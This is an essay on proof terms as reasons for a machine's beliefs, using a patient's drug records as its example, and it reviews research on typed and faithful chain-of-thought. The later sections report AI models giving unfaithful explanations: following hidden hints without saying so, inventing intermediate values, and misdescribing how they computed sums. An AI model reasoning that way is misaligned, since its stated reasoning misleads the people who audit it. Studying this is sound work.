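Most logics of belief describe agents who believe every consequence of their beliefs. In the Amsterdam master's thesis *Explicit belief, Justification terms and Quasi-consistent evidence*, Galema (2025) uses justification terms to describe agents who don't. The agent's evidence is a set of terms. Atomic terms are direct evidence, which may be false, and the rest are arguments the agent has actually put together. An agent can therefore hold contradictory evidence without noticing.

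Once the agent builds a term for False, it considers the largest parts of its evidence that don't contain such a term, and believes only what all of them support. Galema compares this with an earlier system by Kristina Gogoladze, in which evidence consists of bare statements. Suppose an agent derives q from p and "if p then q", then learns that p is false. In the earlier system, the agent gives up p but keeps q. With terms, it gives up q as well, because the argument for q contains the evidence for p. Terms also allow the agent to notice that two records about Ana's drugs conflict without becoming aware of an unrelated conflict about her address.

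Galema adds an operation that joins two arguments for the same conclusion, even if the arguments contradict each other. The joined term can survive as long as one of them does. In Ana's store, the operation could join the argument from warfarin and the argument from her earlier bleed.

To obtain a complete set of axioms, Galema required the agent to have an atomic term for every conclusion it had an argument for. This brought back the first problem. The atomic term for q has no connection to p, so the agent can lose p and still believe q. Galema regards this as a defect and leaves an alternative for future work. Designers of a belief store would introduce the same defect if they had it copy `d1` into Γ as a new premise constant.

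### Two clashing records

Suppose the ward and the family doctor disagree about whether Ana has diabetes:

```
e9   : Diabetic ana
e10  : Diabetic ana → False
```

Applying one record to the other proves False, just as applying `e4` to `d1` did. Any proposition then follows, by a rule here called `absurd`:

```
e10 e9                                  : False
absurd (Safe ana ibuprofen) (e10 e9)    : Safe ana ibuprofen
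```

The checker accepts this term, and it also accepts `d2`, which proves that Ana should avoid ibuprofen. An auditor who reads the new term will notice that a conclusion about ibuprofen rests on two records about diabetes. In a proof with hundreds of premises, the clash would be harder to spot.

Removing `absurd` from the logic isn't enough. A function can ignore its input and return the proof of False, so `λh. e10 e9` proves that Ana is not at risk of bleeding. If the store contains the guideline `r5`, which says that ibuprofen is safe for anyone not at risk, then

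```
r5 ana (λh. e10 e9) : Safe ana ibuprofen
```

reaches the same dangerous conclusion by ordinary steps. The store can search for proofs of False whenever a record arrives, but in a rich logic no procedure can always determine whether the premises are consistent.

Another approach is to keep beliefs separate from facts. *Curry-Howard-Lambek correspondence for intuitionistic belief* (Perini Brogi, 2020) gives proof terms for a logic with an operator □ for belief. A implies □A, because a proof of A is a good reason to believe A, but □A doesn't imply A. If the two records have the types `□(Diabetic ana)` and `□(Diabetic ana → False)`, they prove □False and therefore □P for every P, but they don't prove that ibuprofen is safe. Perini Brogi also proved that normalisation in this system always ends.

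The operator protects the facts, but it makes the beliefs useless, since the agent now believes everything. Aura's `says` handles this better because it has a separate operator for each source.

In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not make every statement provable. Goertzel (2021), in *Paraconsistent Foundations for Probabilistic Reasoning, Programming and Concept Formation*, proposes one for AI, based on Anna Patterson's constructible duality logic. In standard logic, a false premise makes everything provable only if it contradicts the other premises, so Goertzel's claim that a single falsehood is enough is too strong. But a large store of premises is likely to contain such a premise eventually.

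In Patterson's logic, a statement has a pair of values, one for evidence in its favour and one for evidence against it. The pair (1, 0) means true, (0, 1) false, (1, 1) both and (0, 0) neither. Negation swaps the two entries. A statement counts as derivable if its first entry is 1. Let D be "Ana has diabetes", with value (1, 1), and S be "ibuprofen is safe for Ana", with value (0, 0):

```
D                  (1, 1)
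not D              (1, 1)
D and not D        (1, 1)
(D and not D) → S  (0, 0)
```

The contradiction about diabetes is derivable, but S does not follow from it. The drawback is that reasoning by elimination may fail. "D or S" has the value (1, 0) and "not D" has (1, 1), so both are derivable, but S is not. A doctor who knows that Ana takes warfarin or apixaban, and has evidence against apixaban, could no longer automatically conclude that she takes warfarin.

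Goertzel uses the Curry–Howard correspondence to translate this logic into types for programming languages. The argument is mathematical, with illustrations from OpenCog, an AI system that combines several kinds of reasoning over a shared network of knowledge. It doesn't show how well a store built on these types would handle medical records.

### Fifty nearly certain premises

If a proof uses 50 premises, each with a 99% chance of being true, and errors in them are independent, the chance that all 50 are true is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The checker accepts the term just as it would if every premise were certain.

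That figure is a lower limit on the probability of the conclusion, which may be true even if a premise is false. It also depends heavily on the errors being independent. For the same proof term, the chance that all 50 records are true is 0.99 if the only possible fault is a bad import that would corrupt them all together, but 0.5 if no two errors ever occur together.

An auditor who knows how reliable each premise is can use the proof term to combine those figures, but has to count each premise only once. If the premises are independent and each is 99% reliable, the combined reliability is 0.970 for `d1`, which has three premises, and 0.961 for `d2`, which has four. A proof of both conclusions also has a reliability of 0.961, because `d2` already uses all three of `d1`'s premises. Multiplying the two figures would give 0.932, which is too low because it counts the shared premises twice.

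A store that keeps only one term per fact may also understate the support for a conclusion. The argument from warfarin has three premises, and the argument from Ana's earlier bleed has two others, `e5` and `r3`. The chance that at least one of these arguments has all its premises true is 0.9994.

Calling a rule "99% reliable" is ambiguous. It could mean a 99% chance that a guideline holds for every patient, or it could mean that the guideline holds for 99% of patients. In the second case, the rule "for all p" is false, and attaching a probability to it does not make the proof sound.

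Uncertainty can produce a contradiction. With 500 such records, the chance that at least one is wrong is over 99%. It seems reasonable to accept each record and also to accept that at least one is wrong, which is the preface paradox. But adding "at least one of these records is wrong" to the store as a premise could make False provable.

One remedy is to put the probability in the proposition. If `Prob 0.99 A` means that A has at least a 99% chance of being true, a store can use this rule:

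```
from  Prob p (A → B)  and  Prob q A,  derive  Prob (p + q − 1) B
```

The rule doesn't require the premises to be independent. It gives 0.97 for Ana's risk of bleeding and 0.5 for a conclusion that rests on 50 premises, so the conclusion's figure reflects the weakness of a long argument. Somebody still has to supply the figures for the premises, and those figures can be wrong too.

Researchers have worked out related systems in more detail. *The Complexity of Non-Iterated Probabilistic Justification Logic* (2015) studies PJ, a logic that adds probabilities to basic justification logic. Goertzel starts from a collection of possible situations, which an agent might create by deleting random parts of its memory. Averaging the four-valued evidence across these situations gives each statement a strength and a confidence. The two numbers can distinguish a statement with mixed evidence from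 one with hardly any, which a single probability can't. OpenCog's probabilistic reasoning already uses such values, but those values depend on how the agent chose the situations.

### Evidence that expires

The pharmacy's record may have been correct in March and out of date by May. Digital signatures have the same problem. They usually carry a period of validity, and their issuers can cancel them early by adding them to a revocation list. Vaughan and colleagues considered several ways to handle this in Aura.

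The simplest approach leaves the logic unchanged and checks dates when a program submits a proof. A proof with the right type may then fail because a signature in it has expired, and programmers can't reason about such failures within the logic. A signature could also expire after a program builds a proof but before it submits it, so Vaughan and colleagues suggest a transaction mechanism that would guarantee that the proof is current.

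An institution could also limit the number of uses. A linear type requires a program to use a value exactly once, so the institution could issue three permissions of that type for three visits to a file. Such a limit suits permissions better than beliefs, because the fact that Ana takes warfarin can be reused.

The approach closest to a belief store's needs comes from Garg, deYoung and Pfenning, who put time into the propositions. In their logic, `P@[T1, T2]` means that P is valid from T1 to T2. Suppose the pharmacy gave Ana tablets for 30 days, and the guideline on bleeding is due for replacement in the middle of the month:

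```
e1  : Takes ana warfarin      3 March to 2 April
r1  : the guideline           1 January to 15 March
```

If a proof uses both, it supports its conclusion only from 3 to 15 March. An auditor can see this from the dates without asking the pharmacy. But somebody has to choose the dates. The drug may affect Ana's blood for some days after her last tablet, so the risk needs its own rule about time.

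A premise's dates are set before anyone knows whether it will be revoked, so the store also needs a current list of withdrawn premises. In 2008 Vaughan and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which of these designs would best balance simplicity and expressive power.

An auditor reviewing a past decision needs to know why a premise is no longer valid. If Ana finished her tablets on 2 April, the 10 March warning about ibuprofen was well supported. But if the pharmacy withdrew `e1` because the record belonged to another patient, the warning was never well supported, even though its proof term passed every check on the day. A revocation list should therefore give the reason for each withdrawal as well as its date.

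## Is the proof term the reason the machine holds the belief?

Suppose Ana does take warfarin, the guidelines are sound, and everyone reads `Avoid` the same way. Then `r2 ana (r1 ana warfarin e1 e2)` gives a good reason not to give her ibuprofen. But a machine, like a person, can store a good reason for a belief yet hold the belief because of something else.

Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the link between a belief and the reasons behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* uses it to separate the good reasons a person merely has from those for which the person holds the belief. For example, a doctor might have read Ana's record and know the guidelines, but advise her against ibuprofen only out of a habit of advising everyone against it. The advice is right, and the doctor has a good reason for it but doesn't give it for that reason.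 If the pharmacy withdrew the record, the doctor would give the same advice. Bondy and Carter, in *Well-Founded Belief*, compare such cases to doing the right thing for the wrong reasons, and note that bad reasons don't make a belief false.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief based on a reason. On Paul Moser's causal account, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reason must sustain the belief "in a nondeviant manner", because a reason can also cause a belief by an irrelevant route. For example, a tired doctor might rule out every painkiller for Ana, to be safe, just because her record is so long. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes two alternatives. The first requires the reason to seem good to the believer, which is hard to apply to a database. The second requires the believer to be disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing the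 reason. This dispositional account suits machines best because an engineer can remove a reason and check whether the belief changes. The test needs care when a belief has several derivations, since Ana's earlier bleed could keep the warning in place after the record about warfarin is removed.

### Three ways to obtain a term

An inference engine builds the proof term as it derives the fact. It applies `r1` to the records, stores the result as `d1`, and applies `r2` to `d1`. Each application in the term is a step the engine took, and the fact is in the store because of those steps. In this design the term records why the machine holds the belief, at least until the store normalises the term and removes some of the steps.

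The proof term still omits most of what the engine did. The engine may have looked for an earlier bleed first and found none, then gone through a dozen drugs that aren't blood thinners. The guarantees in *Dense Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in a Unified Geometry State*, a 2026 paper on an engine that combines rules with a neural network, likewise concern the logical status of a derivation, not the search that found it. That engine is not allowed to pick one solution of an equation just because it is consistent with the rest, for example. It has to derive that no other solution is possible, however promising the guess looked during the search.

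The proof term also doesn't record why the engine was looking into ibuprofen. Suppose a drug company had configured the engine to look for dangers only in its competitors' painkillers. Every proof term would check and every premise could be true, but the store would still mislead doctors. To detect this, an auditor would need a log of the questions the engine did and didn't pursue.

In the second design, a neural network answers first and another program then looks for a proof. The network might warn Ana because its training text often mentioned ibuprofen next to the word "avoid". If a theorem prover then finds `r2 ana (r1 ana warfarin e1 e2)`, the term records only what the prover found, and it would be the same however the network had reached its answer.

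The proof can still be the reason the whole system holds a belief. If the store accepts an answer only with a proof, and drops the answer when the proof fails, then the entry in the store depends on the proof even though the network's answer doesn't. An auditor therefore has to check whether the prescribing program reads the store or takes the network's answer directly, because the proof affects Ana's treatment only if the program reads the store.

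### Typing a language model's reasoning

The third design checks a language model's reasoning as the model writes it. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Elija Perrier's *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (October 2025) tried to turn these steps into typed programs. It used GPT-5 and GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems.

The system has a handful of rule schemas, which are patterns for steps with fixed input and output types:

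```
Extract-Number : String → ℚ
Compute-Add    : ℚ × ℚ → ℚ
Compute-Mul    : ℚ × ℚ → ℚ
Therefore      : ℚ → Answer
```

Here ℚ is the type of fractions, which include the whole numbers. Numbers also carry units, such as a count or US dollars, and the system rejects a sum of dollars and counts. One problem describes a raspberry bush with 6 clusters of 20 fruit each and 67 scattered fruit. GPT-5 wrote a program that amounts to this:

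```
v1 = 6              [count]
v2 = 20             [count]
v3 = 67             [count]
t1 = v1 × v2 = 120  [count]
t2 = t1 + v3 = 187  [count]
Therefore 187
```

The system turns each program into a typed reasoning graph. Some nodes stand for values and others for uses of a rule, and edges connect each rule to its inputs and output. An acceptance gate then accepts or rejects the graph. The relaxed gate requires a typed path from the premises to the answer, and at least 30% of the steps must have the inputs their rules need. The strict gate raises that share to 80% (one passage of the paper gives 50%), requires consistent units in at least 80% of the operations, and checks that the numbers agree. Even the strict gate is more lenient than a proof checker, which rejects a term for a single bad step.

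For each of 199 problems, the system sampled several programs and took the most common answer among the programs that passed the gate. If none passed, it gave no answer.

| | Accepted runs that were right | Rejected runs that were right | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed gate | 87.2% of 586 | 40.9% of 614 | 69.8% |
| Strict gate | 91.6% of 514 | 42.4% of 686 | 54.3% |
| Answers without steps | – | – | 19.6% |

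The strict gate solved fewer problems than the relaxed one because 87 of the 199 had no run that passed it.

Typing clearly helps to pick out right answers, but the comparison with the 19.6% baseline exaggerates its contribution. The rejected runs were right about twice as often as the baseline, so much of the gain probably comes simply from writing out steps. Without type checking, accuracy was 41.2%. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Three samples for each of 199 problems make 597 runs, not 1,200. Across all 1,200, accepted and rejected, 63.5% were right, yet Perrier reports an accuracy of 35.7% when all runs are included in the vote.

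### Does typing certify faithfulness?

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* calls a successful conversion into a typed proof "a strong, verifiable certificate of its computational faithfulness". The results don't support this, because they could be the same if the model settled on its answer first and wrote the reasoning afterwards. A teacher who gives credit only for correct working will also find that the credited answers are mostly right, even if some students copied the answer and then wrote the working.

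The types are also too weak to certify the answer. In Ana's store, the type of a term is the proposition it proves, whereas in the arithmetic system the type of the conclusion is just Answer, which any number satisfies. A program that added 6, 20 and 67 to get 93 raspberries would satisfy every type and unit rule. The gates also reject some right answers. In another problem, Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June. One program got the right total, $940, but failed the strict gate because it labelled the 60 as a count and then subtracted it from dollars.

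As evidence of faithfulness, Perrier compares the typed programs with GPT-5's reasoning in ordinary language. Every operation matched in 43% of cases, and at least half did in another 38%. But the model wrote both, and it could rationalise its answers consistently in both. Perrier concedes that the written steps needn't be "causally driving the underlying model". No experiment in the paper changes a step to see whether the answer changes.

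*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) gives a definition that requires this. Suppose a problem has a starting value, an intermediate value and an answer. A model reasons step by step if its answer depends only on the intermediate value, even when someone has replaced that value with a wrong one. It skips the step if it computes the answer from the starting value, whatever the intermediate value is. In the raspberry problem, one could change 120 to 130 and let the model continue. A stepwise model would add 67 and answer 197, whereas a model that skips the step would still answer 187. Without the change, both models write the same correct chain, so checking the chain cannot tell them apart.

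### Experiments on stated reasoning

Researchers have run many tests of this kind on ordinary chains of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a simple one in which Yanda Chen and colleagues put an answer in the prompt as a hint. The models usually chose that answer, often when they would have chosen a different one without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Zaman and Srivastava caution that tests based on hints can overstate unfaithfulness.

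Three of the cases in the review show what typing could and couldn't catch:

- While working out the perimeter of a triangle, a model may calculate a side as 16, then use the correct length, 13, without comment. A typed program would expose this, because later steps refer to earlier values by name and the 16 would carry through to the answer.
- Given a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4, a model worked backwards and invented the intermediate value 0.8. A step such as 5 × 0.8 = 4 is correct and well typed, so the checker would accept it.
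- Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of nearby numbers. Asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. `Compute-Add: 36 + 59 = 95` would pass under either method.

These models are old by late-2026 standards, and faithfulness varies widely between models and tasks. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an evaluation of 12 open-weight models in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training method than on size. It also cites a finding that rewarding models only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. Rewarding a model for passing a type checker might do the same, since the reward would depend on how the steps look and not on whether the model used them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which injects errors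 into written reasoning and tracks their effects, links the causal role of the steps to task difficulty.

Looking inside the model helps, but even there, finding similar concepts behind the reasoning and the answer isn't enough to show why the model gave that answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) examined five language models on four datasets. The internal concepts active during written reasoning mostly matched those behind the model's direct answer. But the shared concepts influenced the answer more in some layers than in others, and some of the important ones never appeared in the text.

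A designer can try to make the answer depend on the steps. *CASE* (2026) defines a faithful process as one in which the instruction affects the answer only through the written reasoning. Hiding the instruction when the model answers doesn't fully ensure this, because a model trained this way may write the answer into its reasoning. For arithmetic, an easier method is to have an ordinary program carry out the steps and take its output as the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that translating a task into symbols avoids the problem for structured tasks but doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning. Even then, the program's steps explain the output, but they don't explain why the model wrote them.

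### Supplied facts and learned ones

A language model connected to Ana's store can draw on the premises it receives and on what it learned in training. The experiments show that either can determine its answer. Models that adopted the hinted answer followed the supplied text instead of their own calculation. Other models reached correct answers to mathematics problems despite errors in their written steps, which Barez and colleagues attribute partly to memorised knowledge. Earlier work by Saparov and He, cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that models sometimes ignore relevant premises.

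In Ana's case, it is hard to tell whether a warning comes from the store or from the model's training, because any medical training data probably includes the warning against taking warfarin with ibuprofen. The model could warn her correctly without using `r1` or `r2`, and the proof term would look just as relevant. An auditor would learn more from an invented drug. Suppose the store contained a rule that people who take "velomir" should avoid pears. A model that warned against pears would have to be using the store, since its training contains no such rule.

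Using the store isn't always better. If somebody has entered a false rule, a model that ignores it and relies on medical knowledge instead may protect the patient. But the auditor then can't inspect the basis for the model's advice, and the proof term doesn't show that the advice came from somewhere else.

### Changing a premise

The direct way to find out whether a system relies on a premise is to change the premise and watch what the system believes and does. *Position* (2026) describes a version of this for chains of thought, in which researchers alter the factors that the model called decisive and check whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. For Ana, the test could go as follows, on a copy of the system:

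1. Replace `e1` with a record that Ana takes cetirizine, an allergy drug that isn't a blood thinner. Replacing the record is better than deleting it, because a gap might make the system cautious about everything.
2. Remove any other support for the conclusion, such as the record of her earlier bleed.
3. Let the system update, then check both the store and the program that acts on it.
4. Start again from the original store and change a premise that the term doesn't use, such as Ana's address. The warning should stay.

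| Result of replacing `e1` | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The belief and the warning both disappear | The system relied on the record |
| The belief disappears but the warning stays | The prescribing program uses an old copy, or a model's own knowledge |
| Both stay | The belief has another basis, or the store never rechecked it |
| Warnings for unrelated patients disappear too | The change disrupted the system as a whole |

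The last row is the machine's version of the tired doctor. The record makes a difference to the belief, but by the wrong route.

An auditor could predict most of these results from the code of a plain inference engine. But the auditor has to test a language model many times with different premises, because its output varies and it may rely on the store for one question and on its training for the next. A consistent result would show that the system's belief depends on the premise. To show that it also depends on the intermediate claim, the auditor would have to change `d1` without changing the records.

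### Proofs about the network itself

Changing premises tests a network from outside. Researchers can also prove theorems about a network's behaviour from its weights, the numbers that training has set. These proofs are about the network, not Ana's medication. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, began with 151 very small networks trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned.

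There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so one way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all of them. A shorter proof requires some understanding of how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that the networks give about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, then copy whatever they attend to. They also proved that a network of this type gets a sequence right if it is right on certain related sequences with at most three different numbers, which leaves far fewer cases to check.

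| Proof | Estimated operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use approximations based on the learned algorithm | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining two quantities | 2 million | 34.9% |

Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, shorter proofs tended to leave less of the network's behaviour unexplained. A good explanation gives a short proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the true one. Length alone doesn't measure understanding, since proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. Among proofs of similar length, the guaranteed accuracy was closer to the true accuracy when the explanation fitted the network more closely.

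This seems to conflict with Ana's store, where the short term `r0 ana e1` explains less than the longer one. But whoever set up that store could shorten the proof by assuming a stronger rule. A proof about a network has to start from the actual weights, so the only way to save work is to find structure in them. Gross also told Filan (2025), in episode *40* of the podcast AXRP, that "compact" refers to the time needed to check a proof, not to find it. A short term that sets off a long calculation, like the one `decide` produces, would therefore not count as compact.

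The main obstacle was noise. Each small error in an approximation may be harmless in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst combination of these errors. In one case this made the bound on the error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was useless.

Later work has used such proofs to judge between explanations. Two teams had disagreed about how small networks learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of rearranging five objects. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both had missed. They wrote a program that takes a network and an explanation and returns a lower limit on the network's accuracy that must hold even if the explanation is wrong. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. With the new explanation, the program ran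 three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For the other 55%, the weaker result could mean that the explanation is incomplete or that the proof method is too crude.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) analyzed a layer of neurons with a nonlinear response, which Gross and colleagues' networks lacked. In networks that add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59, each neuron in this layer calculates the area of a thin rectangle. Together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve, which gives the answer. This explanation let them bound the layer's error without trying every pair of numbers.

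However, a proof that part of a network reproduces its behaviour doesn't always identify the mechanism. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) extract subnetworks from image classifiers and prove that they agree with the full network to within a set tolerance across whole regions of inputs, not just on samples. They illustrate different notions of a smallest subnetwork with a toy network whose output always equals its second input. One of its six components alone gives the right output, but so do two others together. Both subnetworks agree with the full network, so agreement can't settle which one is the reason for its output. An auditor who looks inside a network may face the same ambiguity as one who finds two derivations of a fact.

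Statement fidelity matters for these proofs too, because they can be about the wrong network. *TorchLean* (2026), which presents a system for defining and verifying neural networks in Lean, warns that a certificate may be valid for a slightly different network from the intended one, for example because of an export error.

Model size is a greater difficulty. *BlockCert* (2025) extracts and certifies parts of language models with up to three billion parameters, and bounds how errors in one part carry over to the next. But a useful guarantee about an entire language model is much harder to get. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate compact proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks the activity in a network's layers into simpler features. On a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds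 for single layers but not for the whole model.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' project, has moved from proofs to estimates. An estimate calculated from the weights doesn't have to allow for the worst case, so small errors can cancel out. ARC judges an estimate by whether it predicts the network's accuracy better than running the network on random samples with the same amount of computation. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks, and the largest one the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They haven't been able to explain a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers.

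Estimates do work for some larger networks before training. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that for networks with random weights and four layers of 256 neurons, the best methods sometimes matched sampling's accuracy using less than a hundredth of the computation. These methods rely on the weights being random, but training creates the structure that would explain a network's answers. ARC is still working on how to track that structure.
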